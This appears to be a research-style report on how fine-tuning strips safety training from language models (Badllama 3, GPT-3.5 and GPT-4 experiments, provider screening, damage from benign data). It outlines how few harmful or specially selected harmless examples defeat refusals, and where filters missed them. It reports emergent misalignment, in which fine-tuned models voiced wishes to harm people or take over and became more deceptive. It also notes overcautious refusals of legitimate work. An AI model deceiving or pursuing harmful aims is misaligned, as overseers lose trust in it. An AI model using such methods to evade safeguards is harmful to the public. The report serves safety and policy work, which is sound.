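In July 2024 Palisade Research repeated the experiment on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of open-weight models. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safety training from the 8-billion-weight version in 5 minutes for less than $0.50, and from the 70-billion-weight version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes. He submitted the work as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment. His summary for the course, *BadLlama 3*, lists the cost for the small model as zero because the fine-tuning also ran on free computing.

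| Work | Model | Reported cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, October 2023 | Eight models, 7B and 13B | Up to 1 GPU hour | Training on 100 examples |
| Qi and colleagues, October 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under $0.20 | OpenAI's charge for training on 10 examples |
| Gade and colleagues, October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Under $200 | GPU time at $1.50 an hour |
| Lermen and colleagues, October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B | Under $200 per model | Renting one GPU and generating the training data |
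| Volkov, July 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50 | GPU time, with existing training data |

The two prices for a model with 70 billion weights, reported nine months apart, differ eightyfold partly because they cover different things. The $200 was an upper limit and included making the training data, whereas Volkov reused data from the two earlier Palisade papers, about 18,000 examples from one and 5,000 from the other. The higher prices of 2023 also partly reflect how much training the Palisade researchers chose to do. Yang and colleagues used only 100 examples, so they could already have removed a small model's safety training that year for about $1.50, the price of a GPU hour at the rate Gade and colleagues used.

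These figures exclude wages. According to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training*, the AI Alignment Forum post accompanying the paper on the 70B model, one engineer did most of the work. For anyone repeating the experiment without help, a skilled person's time would have cost far more than the GPU.

Volkov describes a longer trend in the time needed to remove safety training, from hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is weak. He took the 24 GPU hours needed to train Alpaca, a Stanford model with 7 billion weights, and scaled that up to a model with 65 billion. Alpaca dates from 2023, and its makers were not removing safety training. For the 2023 figure, he relied on private communication about the 13B model.

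The comparison also mixes two causes of the lower cost. Volkov meant to compare models of similar ability, and Llama 3 8B scores about as well on MMLU as the first LLaMA did with 65 billion weights. Much of the saving therefore comes from developers making small models more capable. The rest comes from faster general-purpose fine-tuning software, which legitimate users wanted too. Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025, but they were already so low that this would hardly change who could afford to remove safety training.

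The comparison with pretraining is more reliable. Gade and colleagues calculate from Meta's figures that pretraining the 13B model took 368,640 GPU hours, worth about $553,000 at the same hourly rate. Removing its safety training cost less than a two-thousandth of that, so it was easily affordable for someone who could never pay to build such a model.

Llama 3 lost its refusals as thoroughly as Llama 2 had. Volkov used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and a second model judged whether the tested model attempted each one. The 70B version attempted 7% of the requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards. For misinformation, the share rose from 40% to 94%. The higher starting share means there was less safety training to remove in that category.

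He concludes that performance did not suffer, which is a little generous. With the standard method, the 70B model's mathematics score fell from 91.6 to 87.0 and the 8B model's from 76.0 to 67.6. The benchmarks were shortened, which makes the scores noisier, but the loss may be real because Yang and colleagues had also found lower mathematics scores in most of their models. Scores on the other tests mostly changed by no more than two or three points, and some rose.

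### Whether the answers were any use

A model can also avoid a request without refusing it by answering a slightly different question, which Gade and colleagues call a deflection. To catch deflections, they had one person rate every answer as unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). The fine-tuned 13B model averaged between moderately and very helpful, while Hartford's model averaged about moderately helpful. A contractor who ranked the models' answers to each question also preferred the fine-tuned model overall, except on hate speech.

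Yang and colleagues had two people rate how harmful their fine-tuned Llama 13B model's answers were. The raters judged 76% of the answers extremely harmful and 18% very harmful. Both teams went beyond counting refusals and found that most answers engaged with the request. But the raters, like GPT-4, could judge only the text. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess how realistic or serious the harms were, and that doing so would require experts in each field.

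*Badllama 3* reports scores on HarmBench, which counts an attempt as a success in most categories, even if the malware a model writes does not run. For copyright, however, the model must reproduce the protected text. Removing refusals did not give the 70B model text it had not memorised, and its copyright score was 33% before fine-tuning and 32% after.

Larger models gave more capable answers once they stopped refusing. The Alignment Forum post *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training* compares how the researchers' smallest and largest altered Llama models responded to a request for a plan by which an AI could kill everyone. One of the ten steps in the small model's plan was to develop a plan, and two others had the same title. The large model's answer was more coherent and specific, though not a practical guide. This is a single example, but it matches the researchers' general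 experience that the larger altered models reasoned better.

Later work on Llama 3 supports this more systematically. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models with and without their safeguards. As the models grew larger, their dangerous capabilities without safeguards increased, and so did the gap between the two versions. A refusal rate near zero therefore matters more in a highly capable model than in a 7-billion-weight model from 2023. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and developers have since released stronger open-weight models, so these results indicate a trend but not the present level of risk. In their May 2024 revision, Lermen and colleagues wrote that the models of the time had limited potential for misuse and that their concern was with future ones.

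### What the teams published and what they withheld

Each team had to decide how much to reveal about a technique that anyone with a little skill could copy. They made different choices, partly because they disagreed about open-weight models.

Yang and colleagues were the most open about their methods, describing in their paper how they made the training data and ran the experiments. They believed secrecy would leave malicious people free to use the technique while defenders remained unaware of it. They support releasing model weights and presented their work as a way to make open models safer.

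Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication because their training data had passed the company's checks, which OpenAI could still improve. They accepted that improved checks might prevent other researchers from reproducing the experiment. They published their code without the data needed to remove a model's safety training, and reasoned that the code added little to what ordinary fine-tuning could already do. They withheld the models' raw answers, apart from some redacted examples, partly because some answers contained what might be real links to malicious websites. They added results on a public set of harmful prompts so that others could check the work.

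The Palisade researchers withheld the most. They released neither the altered weights nor the training data, and did not describe their exact methods. Lermen and colleagues thought that the basic idea, the cost and the results would be enough to convince readers, and admitted that they might still inspire imitators. They wanted to influence policy, and in a post on the Alignment Forum they urged Meta to reconsider releasing its powerful models, on the principle that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution". Warning Meta in advance would have been less useful than warning OpenAI, because Meta could not repair the copies that people had already downloaded.

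Because of this secrecy, nobody outside the team can repeat the 70B experiment exactly, but its results agree with those of the two university papers, which makes up for much of that. The secrecy probably prevented little misuse. The researchers partly conceded this when they pointed out that other people had already published unrestricted versions of Llama 2. The same thing happened with Llama 3. According to Volkov, it took 20 days for someone to publish a high-quality version of the 70B model with its refusals removed.

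## Does keeping a model's weights private prevent it?

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet Qi and colleagues removed most of its safety training with ten examples. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this, because OpenAI would fine-tune the model for customers. But a company that does the training itself can try to stop harmful fine-tuning at several points, and OpenAI did more to stop it after 2023.

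### What a provider controls

The provider of a fine-tuning service can screen the training data, test the altered model and monitor its use. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. The provider also chooses the training procedure, so it can limit how much the weights change or add its own training examples.

The provider can monitor how the altered model is used because every request passes through its servers. If it finds misuse, it can close the account or shut the model down. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), since November 2026 a business with an app built on Google's Gemini models can attach an anonymous label for each of its users to the requests it sends. Google can then trace a violation to a single user and may not have to act against the whole business.

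### How data screening performed in 2023

Qi and colleagues did not try to disguise their harmful examples, but as far as they know, the examples did not trigger the screening that OpenAI had promised in August 2023 or any other safeguard on the service.

To find out whether other tools would have caught it, the researchers ran their 100 harmful examples through three automatic filters.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
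|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public moderation tool | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

Perspective and Detoxify detect toxic language such as insults and threats, so they can miss a polite request for help with a crime. GPT-4 did far better, giving all 100 examples the worst score under the scoring guide from the main experiments.

OpenAI therefore had a model that could recognise this data as harmful, and it said it was already using GPT-4 in its screening. Qi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had set its screening to flag data much less readily than their judge did. A company might do this to avoid rejecting honest customers' data. They also note that screening requires the provider to inspect customers' data, which raises privacy and intellectual property concerns.

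OpenAI seems to have become stricter about fine-tuning data for later models. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, one customer complains that the company rejected a dataset for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini as unsafe. The customer says that OpenAI had accepted the same data for GPT-3.5 and that its public moderation tool flagged none of it. Outsiders can't check whether the data was harmless, but if it was, the stricter screening blocked a legitimate use.

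Screening examples one at a time misses some attacks, because a dataset can weaken safety training even if no single example looks harmful. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) therefore tested an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. It detected 56.2% of the adversarial jobs, with a false positive rate of 1%. If attacks are rare, most of the agent's alarms would still be false. For example, if 100 of every 100,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 999 others, so someone would have to check the alarms before turning customers away.

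### Tests on GPT-4

Qi and colleagues had not fine-tuned GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) did so in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* and found that its safety training was no harder to remove than that of the models Qi's team had fine-tuned. Zhan's team, from the University of Illinois and Stanford, worked with OpenAI as red-teamers.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 harmful examples and tested it with 59 other requests that broke OpenAI's terms. The original model answered 4 of them (6.8%) and the fine-tuned model answered 56 (94.9%). An answer counted even if it also tried to dissuade the user. Three of the four requests the original model answered were borderline, such as one for an email promoting payday loans, so it had refused almost everything that was clearly forbidden. The researchers also wrote 16 harder requests. The fine-tuned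 model answered 10 immediately and the other six after more conversation, while the original model continued to refuse those six.

GPT-4 kept most of its ability, although a weaker model had written the training answers. Its score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, went from 82.0% to 81.3%. The largest drop on any of the five benchmarks was three percentage points, on a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 69.0% on MMLU, so altering GPT-4 produced a much more capable model than altering GPT-3.5 did.

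Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating their work would cost under $245, mostly to pay people to write and check the examples. Their figure for the fine-tuning was $63, which they extrapolated from GPT-3.5's price because OpenAI did not yet generally offer fine-tuning for GPT-4.

After the researchers reported their results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful requests out of training data, but the 340 examples still passed when the researchers wrote their paper. A short time later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) reported that OpenAI blocked that particular dataset.

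Pelrine and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, also submitted their own harmful datasets to OpenAI. The company accepted openly harmful examples for GPT-3.5 but rejected sets of 10 and 100 such examples for GPT-4. It still accepted several datasets meant to teach GPT-4 narrower kinds of harm, such as spreading misinformation about a politician.

It also accepted benign data, as any fine-tuning service must, and some of this weakened GPT-4's safety training considerably. On Qi and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average harmfulness score rose from 1.07 to 4.6 after the most damaging combination of benign datasets. The effect depended heavily on the data, and 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers left the score at 1.13. (A later section discusses why harmless data can have this effect.)

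The figure of 4.6 also depends on the wording of the test requests, which encouraged the model to answer. The original GPT-4 still refused almost all of them, but the original GPT-3.5 scored 4.33 without any fine-tuning, so most of that model's harmfulness came from the wording alone. The fine-tuned GPT-4 received the worst score on 80.8% of its answers with this wording, but on only 3.5% with plain requests. Benign fine-tuning had made GPT-4 much more likely to comply when encouraged, but had not made it comply with whatever it was asked, whereas the harmful examples in Zhan and colleagues' experiment had.

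### Adding refusals to customers' data

If screening misses harmful data, a provider can try to counteract that data by adding examples of refusals to the customer's upload. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with refusals that other researchers had published.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples alone, the model had a harmfulness rate of 91.8%. Adding 10 refusals lowered this to 72.1%, 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and 100 lowered it to 23.0%. The last 50 refusals made little difference, and the final rate was still more than ten times the original model's 1.8%.

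Refusals helped less when the customer's data was harmless. Training on ordinary instructions had raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 refusals lowered it to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%. Qi and colleagues had expected only a partial recovery because OpenAI had also used RLHF to train the original model, while their remedy used only example answers.

They did not measure how much less useful the added refusals would make the model for honest customers. Extra safety data had made Llama 2-Chat overcautious, so a customer might get a model that declines legitimate work. The remedy also works only if the provider controls the training, since anyone with the weights can leave the refusals out.

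### What customers can fine-tune in late 2026

By late 2026, customers could fine-tune few of the most capable closed models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its page listing the products it is retiring. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in the notice.

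The models on offer are also old. OpenAI's guide to training on example answers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, all from April 2025. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide covers training a model to favor answers that a customer's program scores highly. OpenAI offers this method only for o4-mini, also from April 2025. It scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

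Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service and has kept fine-tuning open for longer. In February 2026 it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* by an employee, davevoutila (2026). It also offers fine-tuning of a stronger model, GPT-5. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine tuning* lists the August 2025 version as generally available but by invitation only. Microsoft announced this arrangement in May 2026.

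On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Google had released its more advanced Gemini 4 models earlier that month, and the release notes describe their features in detail but do not mention fine-tuning.

| Provider | Model | Method | Who can fine-tune it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Example answers | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
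| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Scored answers | Customers it invites |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | Scored answers | Customers generally |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Example answers | Existing customers |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Example answers | Customers generally |

OpenAI now also tests each fine-tuned model's behaviour in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If the model fails too many tests in any one category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed. Biological, chemical and cyber weapons have no category of their own, though the one for illegal acts could cover them. The pass marks aren't in OpenAI's guide, so outsiders can't tell how strict the test is. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the training data must also pass an automated screening before training begins.

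Microsoft runs its checks in the same order. It said in March 2025 that it cancels a job if the training data contains harmful content above a set level of severity, and that it tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

Testing a model after fine-tuning can reveal damage done by data that looked harmless and passed screening. But Qi and colleagues showed that an altered model can pass a safety test and still comply with harmful requests in use.

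### How close closed models come to open ones

In January 2024 Henderson, Qi and their co-authors set out the policy implications of their findings in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a brief published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is "much closer" in risk to an open one than policymakers assumed, and that regulators should therefore focus more on how people use models and less on whether the weights are public. They named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to.

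The experiments of 2023 support the view that safety training is easy to remove even when a model's weights are private. Altering GPT-3.5 Turbo was cheap and required no hardware or knowledge of how to run a model. Zhan and colleagues strengthened the case by altering GPT-4, which was more capable than the Llama 2 models that others had altered.

The brief's comparison is weaker once the safety training has been removed. Someone who misuses an altered GPT-3.5 has to send every harmful request to OpenAI from an account that the company can close, whereas an altered Llama 2 runs on a private computer. There is little public evidence of how well providers watch for such misuse. Qi and colleagues saw no sign that any safeguard had detected their work. Zhan and colleagues had OpenAI's cooperation, so their experience is weak evidence of how the company would treat a stranger.

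Providers can also withdraw a model whose weights they keep private, which nobody can do with an altered copy of Llama 2. OpenAI scheduled all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on 23 October 2026, which would include any that customers had trained to be harmful.

The brief's argument also applies only to closed models that customers can fine-tune. In January 2024 it was reasonable to think the industry was heading toward such models, but by late 2026 OpenAI was closing its fine-tuning service and Microsoft was choosing who could fine-tune GPT-5. If a company keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, an outsider would have to steal the weights to remove safety training by fine-tuning.

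## Can harmless training data weaken safety too?

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, though usually much less than fine-tuning on harmful data does. A company could do this by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2-Chat model on two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. These were Alpaca, the data used to train the Stanford model of the same name, and Dolly, from the software company Databricks. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a language model to answer questions about images. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama, and every run went through the data once.

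| Training data | Model | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates vary because each collection has its own standing instructions to the model.

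One hundred openly harmful examples had raised the harmfulness rate to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for the Llama model. Alpaca raised the rate a little under a third as much for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about a fifth as much for Llama. Dolly's roughly 15,000 examples weakened both models less than ten harmful ones did. But the accidental damage was still large. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied fully with nearly one harmful request in three, compared with one in 18 before.

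Careless training tended to make the damage worse. The Llama model's harmfulness rate generally rose further when the researchers adjusted its weights in larger steps than recommended or used smaller batches of examples. More passes through the data did not reliably raise the rate, perhaps because overtrained models also got worse at answering harmful requests.

Refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these subjects less well, or that the cause may lie in the pretraining data, but they did not test either explanation.

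Pelrine and colleagues later found that harmless data could weaken GPT-4's safety training too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites five studies in which fine-tuning on standard instruction datasets made models less safe. By then, researchers were asking which harmless data weakens safety and when it does so.

### Which harmless examples do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that most resemble harmful ones in their effect on a model. Their reasoning starts with a single small training step on an example $z$, which changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The effect on a different example $z'$ is approximately

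$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)\big\rangle$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, which falls as the target answer becomes more likely, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ lists how the loss on one example responds to a change in each weight. The product on the right is positive when training on either example would move the weights in similar directions. If $z$ is a harmless recipe and $z'$ is a harmful answer, a positive product means training on the recipe also makes the harmful answer more likely.

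The researchers used this idea, and a simpler comparison of the model's internal representations, to pick 100 examples from Alpaca. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on them five times with different random seeds and tested it on AdvBench, with GPT-3.5 scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 and the standard deviation across the five runs.

| 100 training examples | Answers that scored 5 | Standard deviation |
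|---|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Random Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Random Alpaca examples about mathematics | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data | 71.0% | 2.0 |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% | 3.0 |

The original model scored no 5s. The selected harmless examples seem to have done slightly more damage than openly harmful ones, but this depends on the measure. The share of answers without a stock refusal phrase was 94.6% after training on the harmless examples and 95.3% after training on the harmful ones. Harmless examples can therefore be about as damaging as harmful ones if someone selects them for that purpose, which an ordinary business would not do.

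But it might well train on lists or arithmetic, and these formats dominated the selected examples. To test whether the format itself mattered, He and colleagues took random Alpaca examples and changed only the layout of the answers, turning them into lists. The share of answers that scored 5 rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. One possible reason is that a model trained to begin with a list item is less likely to begin with an apology. (The next section takes up that explanation.)

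Their experiment with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, is closer to what a business might do. Training on 100 random problems raised the Llama model's accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests that drew an answer rated 5 from zero to 41.0%. The researchers then reversed their ranking and trained the model on the problems least similar to harmful data. The harmful share was lower than with random problems, at 19.4%. Accuracy was also lower, at 19.2%, but that difference is most likely too small to distinguish from chance. The method can help an honest developer choose safer data, although it did not restore the original model's safety.

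The examples selected with the 7-billion-weight Llama also weakened the safety of other models more than random examples did. For Llama 3 8B, the share was 25.9% with random examples and 57.0% with the selected ones. For Gemma 7B, a Google model, it was 34.2% and 49.3%. Some harmless data can therefore weaken more than one model, although the gap was much smaller for Gemma.

### Why one test is not enough

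The standard deviations for the GSM8K runs were as high as 17.5 percentage points, so two companies could train the same model on the same kind of data and end up with noticeably different levels of safety.

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada produced 150 fine-tuned versions of two small open-weight models, mostly using the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, and tested them with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning raised the average share of requests the models fulfilled in every case. Changing only the random seed could shift the result by up to nine points.

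Even a single finished model gave different results when tested again, because chatbots normally pick each token partly at random. The results usually varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. A company that saw only the first answer would have thought the model was safe.

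The size of the increase is less certain than the instability. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the download links in their paper lead to the base versions. If they used the base versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind, since a base model refuses few requests to begin with.

The researchers also trained one model on its own answers to the same questions instead of the datasets' answers. This did far less damage, and with the Dolly questions the model became slightly safer after the first pass. The software and the act of training were the same, so most of the harm must have come from what was new in the datasets' answers, whether content or style.

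The results differed again when GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on the same collections through OpenAI's service. It became safer on average, probably because of OpenAI's own safeguards. However, a few answers contained threats and sexual insults of a kind the researchers had not seen from the original model, so a model that complies with fewer harmful requests can still give worse answers when it does comply.

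### When harmless data moves the boundary

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent explanation, based on how the model responds to the training data before fine-tuning. Safety training makes models refuse some harmless requests, as Llama 2-Chat did with the "Christmas Crack" recipe. Fine-tuning a model to answer such a request trains it to replace a refusal with an answer, just as harmful fine-tuning does with harmful requests. The model may then learn to refuse less in general.

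According to Wang and colleagues, harmless training data weakens safety only when two conditions hold. First, the model's initial behaviour must differ enough from the target answers, which here means it would have refused many of the training requests. Second, the model must have no easy way to fit the examples without changing its general tendency to refuse. If all the wrongly refused requests share some superficial feature, the model can learn to ignore that feature and still refuse harmful requests.

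Their clearest evidence comes from two sets of harmless examples with the same target answers. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 94% of the requests in one set and 91% of those in the other, but only the first set allowed a shortcut. After training on the first set, the model responded to 5% of AdvBench's harmful instructions without a refusal phrase, compared with 69% after training on the second. A third set also lacked the shortcut, but the model had initially refused only 33% of its requests, and after training it responded to 11% of the AdvBench instructions without a refusal phrase. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences mean little, but random variation is unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and 69%.

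In a separate test, the researchers kept the target answers fixed and varied how often the model initially refused the requests, from 6% to 88%. As the refusal rate increased, the average harmfulness score after training rose steadily from 1.07 to 2.03 on the five-point scale. This supports the first condition, though 2.03 is well below the 4.64 that openly harmful data produced in their main experiment with the same model.

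The theory does not explain every case. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 2% of the requests that He and colleagues had selected from Alpaca, so training on them could hardly teach it to stop refusing. Yet training on these examples made the model more harmful than training on ordinary Alpaca data did. Wrongly refused requests are probably one way harmless data weakens safety training, and the format of the answers may be another.

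Training on ordinary Alpaca data had almost no effect on the safety of the newer models in this study. Afterward, two Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model from Alibaba had average AdvBench scores between 1.00 and 1.13, where 1 is a clear refusal. This is more encouraging than the 2023 results, but it doesn't prove that newer models are immune. He et al. had found a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3 8B after training on only 100 random Alpaca examples, so differences in how the two groups trained and tested their models may explain much of the contrast.

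### Losing refusals and acquiring bad aims

Besides making a model comply with harmful requests more often, fine-tuning can make it volunteer harmful ideas in response to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues reported this second effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, describe that experiment and repeat it on a larger scale.

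Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, which the training examples never mentioned. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way. Misaligned answers made up 20% of the total on eight questions the researchers picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the effect was.

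Insecure code can harm whoever runs it, so it is not harmless data. Surprisingly, such a narrow fault in the training data affected answers on unrelated subjects.

When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, they also measured refusals. Higher scores are better throughout this table.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
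| Refusal of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| General alignment | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Avoiding deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Truthfulness | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |

The model trained on insecure code still refused almost every harmful request, though it had become much more deceptive. A company that tested only refusals would have missed the change. Conversely, a model that no longer refuses may show no sign of malice until someone asks for something harmful. "Bad aims" here describes a model's answers, because these tests measure what it writes and do not establish that it has plans of its own.

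Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open-weight models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how the speaker would react to a betrayal. After training on secure code, the largest model finished that sentence by ending the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. Another language model scored the completions, and the researchers counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code.

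Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this test with both random seeds, and three more met it with one. Those two were among the largest models, and larger models were more affected overall. But with so few clear cases, the pattern could instead reflect how particular companies build their models.

The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs with a clear effect, the researchers could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. In the other two, they would have kept 75% and 87%. They could not stop GPT-4o's training early because OpenAI's service returned only the final model, but training it more gently reduced the misalignment by about three-quarters.

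They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented it without losing more than a tenth of task performance. Part of the reason may be that the test questions are about safety and harm, which the medical data directly concerns. They also treated a model as safe once its difference from the secure version was no longer statistically significant, so they could have missed a small effect.

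Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, looking for a model that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong example. This is compatible with the results on early stopping, because a model can perform a task well before it fits the training data as closely as possible. But the result suggests that adjusting the schedule does not replace checking the data and testing the model.

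### What an ordinary business should conclude

A business that fine-tunes a model should test its safety again as if it were a new model, because the developer's published safety results describe the model before the change. Qi and colleagues think that a company building a tutoring app for schoolchildren, for example, should invest in safety as seriously as the original developer did.

Ordinary use won't necessarily reveal a problem. One of the models that Wang and colleagues had weakened refused 3.5% of harmless instructions, compared with 3.0% before. So the company has to test the model with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, using the same standing instructions that its customers' conversations will have. It should repeat the test several times at the settings customers can use, and someone should read a sample of the answers. Fraud and malware deserve particular attention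 because of the pattern Qi and colleagues found. Asking the model a few open questions about its wishes or opinions would help catch changes that refusal tests miss.

Running safety tests on a provider's service can get an account flagged. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in their safety test, and they had to drop those questions. A business would be wise to ask its provider before running such tests.

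A company should check its training data for poor quality as well as openly harmful content, because careless code or bad medical advice could do damage beyond its narrow subject. It should also be wary of fine-tuning a model because it keeps refusing legitimate work, since Wang and colleagues would expect refusals to weaken more widely in that case. It can reduce the risk by following the recommended settings, stopping when the model does the job well enough, and mixing in examples of refusals, although these restored only part of the lost safety in Qi and colleagues' tests.

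How much effort this deserves depends on who will use the model. Strangers can ask a public chatbot for malware, but they can't reach a tool that sorts invoices for a few employees. With an open-weight model, the business may be the only one to test the altered version before customers use it. Qi and colleagues also warned in 2023 that the law did not settle who would be liable if a customer's fine-tuning removed a safeguard and someone was harmed. They added that the fine-tuning might break the legal link to the original developer.

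## Why does so little training undo so much?

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough to make chat models comply with harmful requests of many other kinds. Qi and colleagues noted in 2023 that networks with this many weights can fit almost any data, even examples with random labels, so it is no surprise that a large model can learn ten answers. This capacity does not explain why so few training steps suffice, why the effect spreads to requests outside the training data, or why the model's ordinary abilities survive.

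### Safety training leaves the knowledge in place

The simplest explanation is that a model learns how to write malware or scam emails during pretraining, and safety training mainly changes when it writes them. If so, harmful fine-tuning only has to make the model willing to use abilities it already has. Meta's LIMA researchers had proposed the more general idea that later training mostly teaches a model what style of answer to give.

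Base models provide good evidence for this explanation. On the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 study, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and the base version of Gemma-7B to 85.4%. Their chat versions did so for 0% and 2.1%. The models could therefore answer such instructions before safety training began. If the explanation is right, removing refusals also cannot supply knowledge a model never had, which fits Volkov's finding that an altered Llama 3 reproduced no more copyrighted text than the original.

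This explains why removing safety training takes so little training compared with pretraining, but not why it takes five steps instead of five thousand. Not everything a model learns late is so fragile. Chat models also learn to follow instructions after pretraining, and harmful fine-tuning leaves that skill intact. This is probably because each harmful example pairs an instruction with an obedient answer, which reinforces instruction-following while contradicting the refusals.

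### A toy example

A toy example shows what happens when training contradicts a model's habits. Suppose that a single number $z$ sets the chance $p$ that a model complies with any harmful request:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Safety training has left $z$ at −4, so the chance $p$ of a compliant answer is 1.8%. Fine-tuning on a compliant answer reduces $-\log p$. The slope of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, so a training step of size one adds $1-p$ to $z$.

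| Steps taken | $z$ | Chance of complying | Amount the next step adds to $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 1.8% | 0.98 |
| 1 | −3.02 | 4.7% | 0.95 |
| 2 | −2.06 | 11.3% | 0.89 |
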